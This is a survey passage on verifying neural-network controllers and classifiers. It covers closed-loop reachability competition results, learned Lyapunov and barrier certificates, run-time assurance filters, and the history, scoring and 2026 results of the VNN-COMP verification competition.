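The table gives results for some of the other problems, with times in seconds. "Refuted" means that the tool found a real violation.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, stay within limits for 20 s | Proved, 9 | Proved, 3 | Proved, 66 |
| Unicycle (a simple car), reach a target | Proved, 8 | Proved, 11 | Proved, 7 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Undecided | Proved, 67 | Proved, 825 |
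| Airplane | Refuted, 7 | Refuted, 6 | Refuted, 2 |
| Quadrotor, reach and hold a height | Proved, 33 | Proved, 3,466 | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 | Proved, 135 | Undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2 | Proved, 22 | Proved, 8 |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | – | Undecided |

A dash means Sasaki and colleagues give no result. Immrax has results for only five of the 12 problems. In one of them, a single pendulum, it refuted the requirement that the other three tools proved. The results differ because the controller meets the requirement when it holds each command fixed for 0.05 seconds but fails when it acts continuously. A small change in timing can therefore decide whether a system is safe.

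The tools' strengths differ a lot. For the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, CORA proved the required property in half a minute. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 1,024 sets and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range was a hundredth as wide in each of six directions.

Training can matter as much as the choice of tool. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single points. This method is the closed-loop counterpart of certified training. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the other.

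No tool solved the docking problem as originally specified. A spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target, and this curved limit is harder to check than a box-shaped one. Simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's enclosure of the possible states grew too large to be useful. Balancing a pole on a cart is also hard to verify, because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and every step can add error. CORA verified it only when each starting range was cut to 40% of its original width.

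One problem uses VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. An aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, descending at one of four rates, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically. The pilot may choose among several accelerations that fit the advice. The tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach fixed one rule for choosing, such as always taking the middle value, instead of considering all the choices together. With that rule, they proved safety for the two slower rates and refuted it for the two faster ones.

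The refutations don't necessarily mean that the networks gave bad advice. At the fastest rate, 28.5 feet per second, an aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder is only 97 feet above it two seconds later, even with the strongest upward acceleration in the model. No controller could have met that requirement, so the specification is at fault.

### Small controllers and the same 12 problems

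None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers can analyse far larger networks outside a feedback loop, so size is probably not the main obstacle. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is the repeated interaction between network and plant. A loose bound on a classifier makes one proof fail, but in a feedback loop it also makes all the later bounds looser.

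Work outside the competition supports this explanation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) includes an example with 270 state variables, so a large number of variables doesn't always make verification impractical. Nonlinear motion is harder to handle. In *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (2026), Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues write that efficient techniques exist for linear systems but few scalable ones exist for nonlinear systems. Two of these researchers, Mykel Kochenderfer and Clark Barrett, had worked on Reluplex nine years earlier. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward analysis with the backward analysis that Bak and Tran used, and reports that the combination performs better.

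The 2026 competition reused the 12 problems from 2025, and the tools proved and refuted essentially the same ones. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote part of the software. Keeping the problems fixed makes such progress easy to measure, and some are still unsolved. But the developers know the problems in advance and adjust their tools' settings for each one, so the tools would probably do worse on an unfamiliar system. Sasaki and colleagues call for larger networks, richer plants and harder requirements.

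The problems are also simpler than real driving or flying. The networks receive exact speeds, angles and distances rather than camera images. The requirements cover only a fixed time, from 0.4 seconds for one pendulum problem to 40 seconds for spacecraft docking. Computing more steps extends a proof only a little and lets errors grow, whereas a Lyapunov function can cover all future time.

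## What did control theory add to verification?

Most of the verifiers described so far check a finished network. Control engineers prefer to design the controller and the proof together, as some did in the 1990s when they derived learning rules from Lyapunov functions. If the proof fails, they can change the controller, the size of the network or even the task. Everett noted in 2021 that researchers still rarely built verification into neural network training.

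It can help to design a controller with verification in mind. No tool in the 2026 ARCH competition solved its spacecraft docking problem as originally specified. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, worked on a similar problem, and several reachability methods failed on it. So they made the controller easier to verify before they trained it. They cut each hidden layer from 256 neurons to 20, switched to ReLUs, and started the spacecraft within 5 metres of its target instead of 150. They could then prove that the spacecraft always docks eventually. They also trained a controller together with a certificate that proves the controller is safe.

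Part of this success came from making the task easier. The spacecraft's speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance, so within 5 metres the limit hardly changes.

### Learning a Lyapunov function

A Lyapunov function gives a guarantee for all future time, but engineers must first find one. They often treat a system as linear near its resting point, which makes the function easy to compute but valid only in a small region. They can also search among polynomials, but some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

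Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used a neural network as the Lyapunov function V. A training program, the learner, adjusts V and the controller together. At each sample state x it computes a penalty,

$$\max(0, -V(x)) + \max\left(0, \frac{dV}{dt}\right) + V(0)^2,$$

which is above zero if V is negative at x, if V is rising there, or if V isn't zero at the resting point. A second program, the falsifier, then searches the whole region for a state that breaks the Lyapunov conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and trains again. If there is none, the proof is complete.

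Suppose a plant obeys dx/dt = x³ + u for x between −2 and 2, and the learner starts with the controller u = −x and the function V = x². Then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2x(x^3 - x) = 2x^2(x^2 - 1).$$

V never rises between −1 and 1, so samples from that range show no problem. But the falsifier finds a violation at x = 1.5, where V rises at a rate of about 5.6. The learner adds this state to its samples and strengthens the controller to u = −3x. Now dV/dt = 2x²(x² − 3), which is negative at 1.5 but positive at 1.9, so the falsifier finds another violation. With u = −5x, dV/dt = 2x²(x² − 5), which is negative everywhere in the range except at zero. The falsifier finds no violation, and the controller is provably stable. In the real method, V also changes from round to round.

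Chang and colleagues used dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, as the falsifier. If dReal reports no violation, there is none, but a violation it reports may be slightly wrong. These false alarms don't matter here, because each one gives the learner another sample. The search excludes a tiny ball around the resting point, where the numbers are too close to zero for reliable arithmetic.

For an upright pendulum with two state variables, Chang and colleagues proved the conditions for all states within a distance of 6 from the resting point. The polynomial method covered only an ellipse measuring 1.75 by 1.2. Harder systems took much longer. For a two-link robot with four state variables, learning took about 235 times as long as for the pendulum, and checking took about 760 times as long. For this robot and a six-variable model of a hovering aircraft, they also relaxed the conditions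 slightly to avoid numerical trouble, so those two proofs are weaker. Their controllers were almost always linear, so the neural network served mainly as the certificate.

Other researchers have since varied the loop. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), the controller is also a neural network, and a mixed-integer solver finds the violations. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) avoids such "expensive verifiers" during training and finds violations by gradient search, much as an adversarial attack does. This is faster, but a proof still requires a verifier after training. *PolarNet* (2026) presents a network whose structure gives V a single minimum whatever the weights are, so the network doesn't have to learn this property.

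### Filtering commands with barrier functions

Engineers often need safety without stability. For example, a car has to stay on the road but doesn't have to settle at one point on it. In their survey *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) argue that control theorists had paid much less attention to safety than to stability. They describe functions h that are positive in safe states, negative in unsafe states and zero on the boundary between them.

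In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved, under mild conditions, that a system stays in its safe set exactly when h is not falling at any point on the boundary. Some later methods required that h never fall anywhere, which is too strict, because a car could then never get closer to the one ahead. The modern condition, in its simplest form, is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -a\,h,$$

where a is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. So h can shrink no faster than exponential decay, which never reaches zero.

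Imagine a robot on a track that must not cross a line at x = 10 metres. Its controller sets its speed directly, so dx/dt = u. Take h = 10 − x, the distance to the line, and a = 1. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes

$$u \le 10 - x.$$

Suppose a = 1 and a neural network always commands 3 metres per second. At x = 4 the limit is 6, so the filter passes the command unchanged. At x = 8 the limit is 2, so the filter outputs 2, the permitted speed closest to 3, and at x = 9.5 it outputs 0.5. The robot gets ever closer to the line without crossing it. Before the line, the filter would pass any command to reverse. If a bump pushes the robot to x = 10.2, the limit becomes −0.2, which drives the robot back. With a = 3, the filter would change the network's command only in the last metre before the line.

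Most machines need several commands at once. For the kind of plant that Ames and colleagues consider, the condition is linear in those commands, so the filter can find the smallest permitted change by solving a small optimisation problem at every moment. The filter needs the plant's equations and current state but no information about the network.

The difficult part is choosing h. The robot can change speed instantly, but the braking car from the previous section needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If an obstacle is 50 metres away, a crash is already unavoidable, although the distance is still positive. A suitable h for this car must include its speed v as well as the distance d:

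$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

Here h is −40, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. School physics gives the formula for a car, but finding one for a complicated machine with limited forces is much harder.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

Run-time assurance makes verification easier by keeping a simple, trusted controller as a backup. NASA's limits on its F-15 neural network were an early, related approach. In the version called Simplex, a monitor predicts the state that each command would lead to. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) states that the command passes unaltered if the predicted next state is safe, and otherwise the backup controller takes over.

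"Safe" has to mean that the backup could still prevent an accident from the predicted state. Suppose the same car is 95 metres from an obstacle and its network commands it to hold its speed for another 0.1 seconds. The car would then be 92 metres away, which is still enough room to stop, so the monitor allows the command. Repeating the command would leave only 89 metres, which is too little, so the monitor rejects it and applies the brakes at 92 metres. The car stops with 2 metres to spare.

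Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that verifying the monitor and backup doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex. Engineers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof. But sudden switching can wear out machinery or alarm passengers, and some machines have no easy safe state. An aeroplane can't stop as a car can, so it has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle.

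The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers had ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and this ranking was critical to its acceptance. One pilot thought a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off.

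Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, combined barrier functions with a backup manoeuvre and tested the result on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with the command for a level turn, giving the turn more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 tests, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, although it bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. It exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g. The flights are good evidence that such a filter can work on a real aircraft, but the filter supervised a human pilot, not a neural network.

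Neither kind of filter ensures that the machine does its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most work of this kind concerns immediate dangers such as collisions. Its method also checks whether the car can still complete its route.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and quadratic constraints

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set, so engineers don't have to guess h or settle for what one backup manoeuvre can achieve. It treats safety as a game between the controller and disturbances such as wind. For every state, it computes the smallest safety margin the system will ever have under the best control and the worst disturbances. The states where this margin isn't negative form the safe set.

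The margin is the solution to a partial differential equation, which is usually solved on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and six require a trillion. Singletary and colleagues say that this "curse of dimensionality" rules the method out in practice for systems with many variables.

Quadratic constraints come from robust control, where engineers describe a component they can't model exactly by inequalities between its inputs and outputs. In 2019 Mahyar Fazlyab, Manfred Morari and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania applied the idea to neural networks. A ReLU with input b and output f satisfies

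$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f(f-b) = 0.$$

The last equation holds because the output is always either zero or equal to the input. For the absolute-value network, with outputs f₁ and f₂ from its two ReLUs, the equations are f₁(f₁ − x) = 0 and f₂(f₂ + x) = 0. Together with y = f₁ + f₂, they imply

$$1 - y = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-y)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 - f_2 - x)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x^2).$$

Squares are never negative, and neither is 1 − x² when x is between −1 and 1, so y can't exceed 1. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation, can search for such combinations automatically. Many Lyapunov functions are also quadratic, so engineers can cover the network and the plant with a single inequality. Everett counts semidefinite methods among those that give tighter bounds but take more computation.

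The same year, control and machine learning researchers founded Learning for Dynamics and Control, an annual conference that first met at MIT in May 2019. Pappas and Ali Jadbabaie, co-inventor of barrier certificates, were among its early organisers. The conference shows that many control theorists had come to see learning as part of their subject. It is weaker evidence of interest in verification, because much of the work there is about learning a system's behaviour from data or improving a controller's performance.

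### Which learned certificates can tools verify exactly?

Recent papers show progress in exact checking. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses an existing tool, SEEV, to check neural networks of different sizes as barrier functions for a satellite approaching another. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains and checks Lyapunov functions for several systems. The times reported for the satellite cover only checking, while those for *Hyperlyve* also include training.

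| System | State variables | Certificate | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, 2 layers of 8 neurons | 6 | Barrier | Proved | 50 s |
| Satellite, 4 layers of 8 neurons | 6 | Barrier | Proved | 253 s |
| Satellite, 8 layers of 16 neurons | 6 | Barrier | Undecided | Over 2 hours |
| Satellite, 16 layers of 16 neurons | 6 | Barrier | Refuted | 6 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | Lyapunov | Proved | 11 s |
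| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | Lyapunov | Proved | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model, no controller | 6 | Lyapunov | Proved | 8 s |
| Epidemic model, no controller | 10 | Lyapunov | Proved | 77 s |

Hyperlyve is fast because a ReLU network divides the state space into regions and is linear within each one. The slope of V is then constant in each region, so only the plant's equations are nonlinear. The program checks the regions in parallel and returns a violation from every region that has one, which gives the learner more examples to learn from.

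Hyperlyve checked the finished robot-arm function in 143 seconds on ordinary processors. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which used a graphics processor, and Vibecheck both ran out of time after an hour. But Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking such functions is co-NP-complete, so some cases will probably remain too hard for any tool.

The ten-variable result is less impressive than it looks because the epidemic model has no controller and its Lyapunov function has only 107 regions. The robot arm has four variables but took about 40 times as long, and its proof covers only joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the resting position.

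### Wrong models and too many variables

All these guarantees depend on a model of the machine being controlled, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model. The F-16's small violations of its acceleration limit happened because the model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands.

The usual solution is to include the possible error in the model. If the robot on the track may move up to 0.5 metres per second faster than commanded, the filter can require u + 0.5 ≤ 10 − x. The filter then commands a stop half a metre before the line. This works if the error never exceeds 0.5 metres per second, which engineers have to establish by measurement. A larger allowance makes the robot more cautious. Singletary and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a filter based on a simplified model can give practical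 guarantees for the full system.

Certificates are also hard to find when there are many variables. According to Henzinger and colleagues, the computation needed to find and check one grows exponentially with the number of variables. Engineers can avoid this by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state during operation, as the F-16 filter did. They then need to know only a small safe set in advance, and the simulation shows whether the machine can still reach it. But long predictions are more sensitive to noise and modelling errors.

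Henzinger and colleagues also proposed checking a learned certificate while the system runs, and only at states the system could soon reach. Their monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, fast enough for the satellite's controller, which acts every 100 milliseconds. It found faults in the barrier function that SEEV had been unable to prove valid or invalid in two hours. The monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in about half of them when it checked 20 seconds ahead. An alarm means that the certificate fails at a state the satellite might reach, not that a collision is certain.

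If the satellite is already close to the edge of the safe set, the alarm may come too late for a backup to help. The monitor also predicts the satellite's motion from a model, so it makes a large number of variables easier to handle but doesn't correct for errors in the model.

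## How did workshops and competitions build a community?

By 2018, control engineers, formal methods researchers and machine learning researchers were all building tools to verify neural networks. They published at different conferences, and developers often tested their tools on problems they had chosen themselves. A few small workshops brought the three groups together. A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, then gave them shared test problems and file formats, and ranked their tools.

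### Workshops at larger conferences

The Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) began in 2018 as a side event of CAV, the verification conference. Clark Barrett and Guy Katz, who had both worked on Reluplex, helped build an audience for such meetings. In April 2019 Barrett opened vnn-list, a mailing list for the field, and a day later Katz used it to announce the second FoMLAS, in New York City.

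The organisers of VNN-COMP trace the competition to a different meeting, the VNN 2019 workshop at a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In early 2020, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University, whose group came from hybrid systems research, sent out the calls for a second workshop and the first competition. By 2021 the competition was part of FoMLAS.

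Machine learning researchers held their own workshops on formal verification at ICML, one of their main conferences, in 2022 and 2023. Some speakers came from other fields. Developers of PyRAT and Caterina Urban, a specialist in abstract interpretation, presented a way of splitting inputs, and roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University presented work on cameras that move slightly. Control engineers held a workshop called VNNCS at the American Control Conference in 2025.

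In 2024 FoMLAS became the International Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), with its own published proceedings. SAIV met in Zagreb in 2025 and in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026, both times alongside CAV. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, includes the FoMLAS years and calls the Lisbon meeting the ninth, while Ladner and colleagues call it the third.

The competition gradually became the centre of this community. Of the 14 discussions started on vnn-list between 2022 and February 2026, nine were about running the competition and two about its file format. The competition's organisers also come from several of the older fields. In 2026 they included Johnson, Stanley Bak and Tobias Ladner, who work on reachability, and ThanhVu Nguyen and Haoze Wu, who work on SMT-style solvers.

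### From a friendly comparison to a ranking

The first VNN-COMP, in 2020, had no winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could fairly compare the running times. Brix and colleagues add that only one team attempted all three categories of network.

In 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of about equal cost. Each team chose either a machine with many ordinary processors or one with a graphics processor. The organisers also required each network to be written in ONNX, an existing file format, and each property in VNN-LIB. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who had built the 2010 verifier NeVer, helped to develop VNN-LIB.

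A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property, not the property itself. If the property is that the absolute-value network from earlier sections keeps y below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, the file contains the constraints −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5. The answer "unsat" therefore means the property holds.

Installing the tools by hand took a lot of correspondence with the teams, so the organisers automated the process in 2022. A team entered the address of its code on a website. The site then started a rented machine, installed the tool, ran it on sample problems and showed the team the output live. Teams could repeat this as often as they needed.

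The first version of VNN-LIB caused trouble for years. It had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and some programs accepted files that others rejected. It also couldn't express some simple properties, such as that the absolute-value network's output y is never less than its input x, because the format didn't allow a constraint to compare an output with an input. The developers of one aircraft benchmark got around this by adding a connection that copied the inputs to the network's output. Another team needed sines and cosines to describe a power grid and had to build them into the network.

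Cordeiro and colleagues had criticised these limits. Matthew Daggitt announced VNN-LIB 2.0 in December 2025. It has a formal grammar, allows nonlinear formulas, and can refer to several networks at once. In 2026 every benchmark in the main track was available in both the old and new versions, and four others were available only in the new one.

The table compares five of the seven competitions. A benchmark is a set of related problems, and the parameters are the numbers set during training.

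| Year | Teams | Scored benchmarks | Parameters in largest network | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 0.86 million | No ranking | No ranking |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | 42 million, mostly zeros | alpha-beta-CROWN | VeriNet |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | 138 million | alpha-beta-CROWN | MN-BaB |
| 2025 | 7 | 25 | At least 138 million | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
| 2026 | 11 | 30 | 138 million | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck |

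The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and exclude an eighth team that withdrew. NeuralSAT also came second in 2024, according to George Mason University's *George Mason's ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader in AI* (2025).

The growth in network size between 2020 and 2022 was less impressive than the parameter counts suggest. The 42-million-parameter network in 2021 looked up entries in a database, and nearly all its parameters were zero, so compressing the file made it more than a hundred times smaller. The 138-million-parameter network is a real image classifier, but some of the problems about it let only one pixel change. When so little of the input can vary, many of the network's ReLUs are likely to stay either on or off, and the verifier has much less to compute.

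### The 2026 results

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The organisers ran the tools on up to 3,618 problems about 553 networks, and 3,373 of those problems belonged to the main track. A benchmark goes into the main track if at least half the participants vote for it. The others form an extended track with its own ranking.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero for "don't know". The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100, which makes small benchmarks count as much as large ones. With 24 benchmarks in the main track, the highest possible score was 2,400.

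| Tool | Institution | Score | Problems settled | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | University of Illinois and others | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | CEA-List | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | Vanderbilt University | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
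| Bright | University of Kent | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | Vanderbilt University | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | University of New South Wales | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | Stony Brook University | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | None | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN's team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them jointly with another university, but the tool's scores show no sign that this helped. It got the full 100 points on each of the 17 benchmarks that other people proposed, and lost points only on three of its own team's benchmarks.

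Vibecheck did surprisingly well. It received no penalties and settled only 56 fewer problems than alpha-beta-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. They also worked on nnenum, a tool that has competed since 2020, which came eleventh. The comparison is a little unfair to nnenum because it runs on ordinary processors and attempted only about half of the benchmarks.

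Vibecheck is good evidence that an AI model can combine published methods into a leading verifier. It is weaker evidence that the model can invent new methods, since its developers call only one component, the program that handles splitting, "maybe new". The task also suited a programming agent unusually well, because there were thousands of practice problems, other teams had published their code, and a program could check many of the answers automatically.

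Tools like this could make the competition easier to enter. Teams have to support many kinds of network to rank well, and Brix and colleagues suspected that this effort discouraged people from taking part. In 2022, 18 tools registered but only 11 competed. Of the eight tools from 2020, only nnenum and NNV remain. Six of the 13 tools in 2026 had not competed the year before, although one of them, n2v, is a rewrite of NNV in another programming language.

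### What the tools have to prove

ACAS Xu, with the ten properties from the Reluplex paper, is the oldest benchmark still in use and provides a rare measure of progress over time. Reluplex spent about 110 hours on the first property and ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks. In 2026 PyRAT proved the same property for all 45 in under three seconds each, excluding startup time. Some of the improvement comes from faster computers.

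VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, is at the other end of the scale. The 18 properties to be verified allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 colour values of a photograph. After the 2022 competition, Brix and colleagues listed large networks with many changing inputs among the field's remaining challenges. In 2026 alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties.

Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The benchmark on vision transformers has two networks with at most 76,000 parameters each, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved only 123 of its 200 properties. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, multiply computed values by each other, and bounds on such products are harder to keep tight than bounds on a ReLU. The benchmark already makes the task easier by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard operation with a simpler one.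 The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

Several benchmarks concern machines. In one, a network generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. Because the two networks together take only five numbers as input, a verifier can cover a whole range of pictures without treating every pixel as a separate unknown. The proof covers only pictures the first network can produce, and real photographs may differ.

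In another benchmark, tools try to prove that a Lyapunov function decreases for a simulated quadrotor drone. The combined network has only 275 parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, while the next best tool settled nine. The benchmark's developers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

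The largest benchmark, safeNLP, has 1,080 problems about sentences. Some concern people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the others concern medical questions that it could be dangerous to answer badly. A small network has to recognise such sentences. To create a problem, the developers proceed as follows:

1. Take a sentence that the network should recognise.
2. Create variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing.
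3. Use a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all these lists.
5. Ask the verifier to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The best tools proved 418 of these properties and refuted the other 662. But a point inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence, so a refutation doesn't always reveal a practical fault. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

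The traffic sign benchmark has 45 properties, and its networks round many of their internal values to 1 or −1. Alpha-beta-CROWN found violations of 36 properties, and the other nine have been neither proved nor disproved.

### Can the answers be trusted?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a tool that reports a proof usually returns only "unsat", and the organisers don't know the right answer for most problems.

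In 2021, tools could report a violation without supplying a counterexample, the input that causes it, so the organisers had to decide what to do when tools disagreed. They considered letting the majority decide, or counting a tool's answer as wrong only if it contradicted all the others. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, admit that the outvoted tool might have been right under either rule. The choice of rule could change which tool came third, so the organisers awarded two third places. Since 2022, tools have had to supply a counterexample when they report a violation.

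Penalties discourage guessing but don't prevent it. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 150/160, or about 94%. SobolBox, for example, runs the network on many well-spread inputs, searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but in 2026 SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks. On the benchmark with generated pictures of cars, 19 of its 21 answers were right, but the penalties for the other two reduced its score to zero.

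The organisers' penalty counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955 penalties. Its developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute programming error corrupted its counterexamples, and this probably explains most of them. NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on safeNLP and lost all its points there as a result. If those 86 answers had scored zero, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT by between a fraction of a point and just over a point.

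### Rounding errors and the 2026 rule

Some disagreements come from rounding. The common 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits. If a program using this format adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, the result is 0 instead of 1. Errors like this can undermine a proof, whether they occur in the network or in the verifier's own calculations.

Bak and colleagues list only one of the 12 tools in the 2021 competition, ERAN, as fully accounting for rounding errors, though not in the outside solver it used. Accounting for them could make its calculations up to 64 times slower. Most teams accept the risk because these errors rarely lose them points and faster tools score higher.

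Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a tiny amount, so two opposite answers could both be counted as correct. Suppose the property is that the absolute-value network's output never exceeds 1, which is true for x between −1 and 1. The input 1.00001 gives an output above 1 but lies just outside the permitted range. If the organisers' tolerance allowed this input, they would accept both the counterexample and another tool's proof that the property holds.

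Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers then run the network on it with one fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but no other tool loses any.

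This is a reasonable compromise, but two tools can still earn points for opposite answers. If the property is that y stays below 1.00005, the input x = 1 gives an output of 1, which is only 0.00005 short of a violation. A tool that reports this input gets full points even though the property is true.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead treats a network as ordinary program code, rounding included. It introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 pieces of C code ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. The right answer for each is known in advance, in some cases because the developers tested every possible input.

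### Problems with known answers

VNN-COMP also has benchmarks that test the verifiers themselves. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built SAT ReLU by turning each of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, into a small network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. CORA made one mistake, and SuperSimple received 14 penalties.

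SoundnessBench, from alpha-beta-CROWN's team, is closer to ordinary verification problems. The team designed some of the problems to contain violations that standard attack programs are unlikely to find. An unsound verifier may report a proof for one of these problems, and the organisers can show that it is wrong. On this benchmark, alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 violations and received its only penalty of the competition. Vibecheck found 39 without a penalty and scored higher than alpha-beta-CROWN. NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties.

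The vision transformer benchmark shows why such tests matter. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than any other tool. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it because its developers had removed nearly all the problems for which an attack could find a violation. A program that always answered "unsat" would probably also have received full marks. ACT's ten penalties on two other benchmarks are a reason for caution. Ignoring its transformer results would not have changed the order of the top two tools.

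ACT's developers have their own method for finding such faults, which is to run the network on sample inputs and check every neuron's value against the bounds that the verifier computed. If the bounds for a neuron are 0 and 1 but a sample input produces 1.2, the verifier has a bug, even if its final answer is right. Like any testing, this method can't rule out errors.

A better solution is for verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked, as Marabou does with a method that Katz, Barrett and others published in 2022. But a proof grows with the number of cases, and the fastest tools use graphics processors to consider huge numbers of cases. The competition doesn't require proofs yet.

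### Tuning, and the pull towards local robustness

Teams may tune their tools separately for each benchmark, and in 2022 they could in practice do so for each network. The organisers have tried to limit the effect of tuning by generating new problems at random before the final runs, but the teams usually know the networks in advance. A winning tool may therefore perform much worse on an unfamiliar network. Brix and colleagues suggested restricting tuning, and Ladner and colleagues still list this as a future option. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning.

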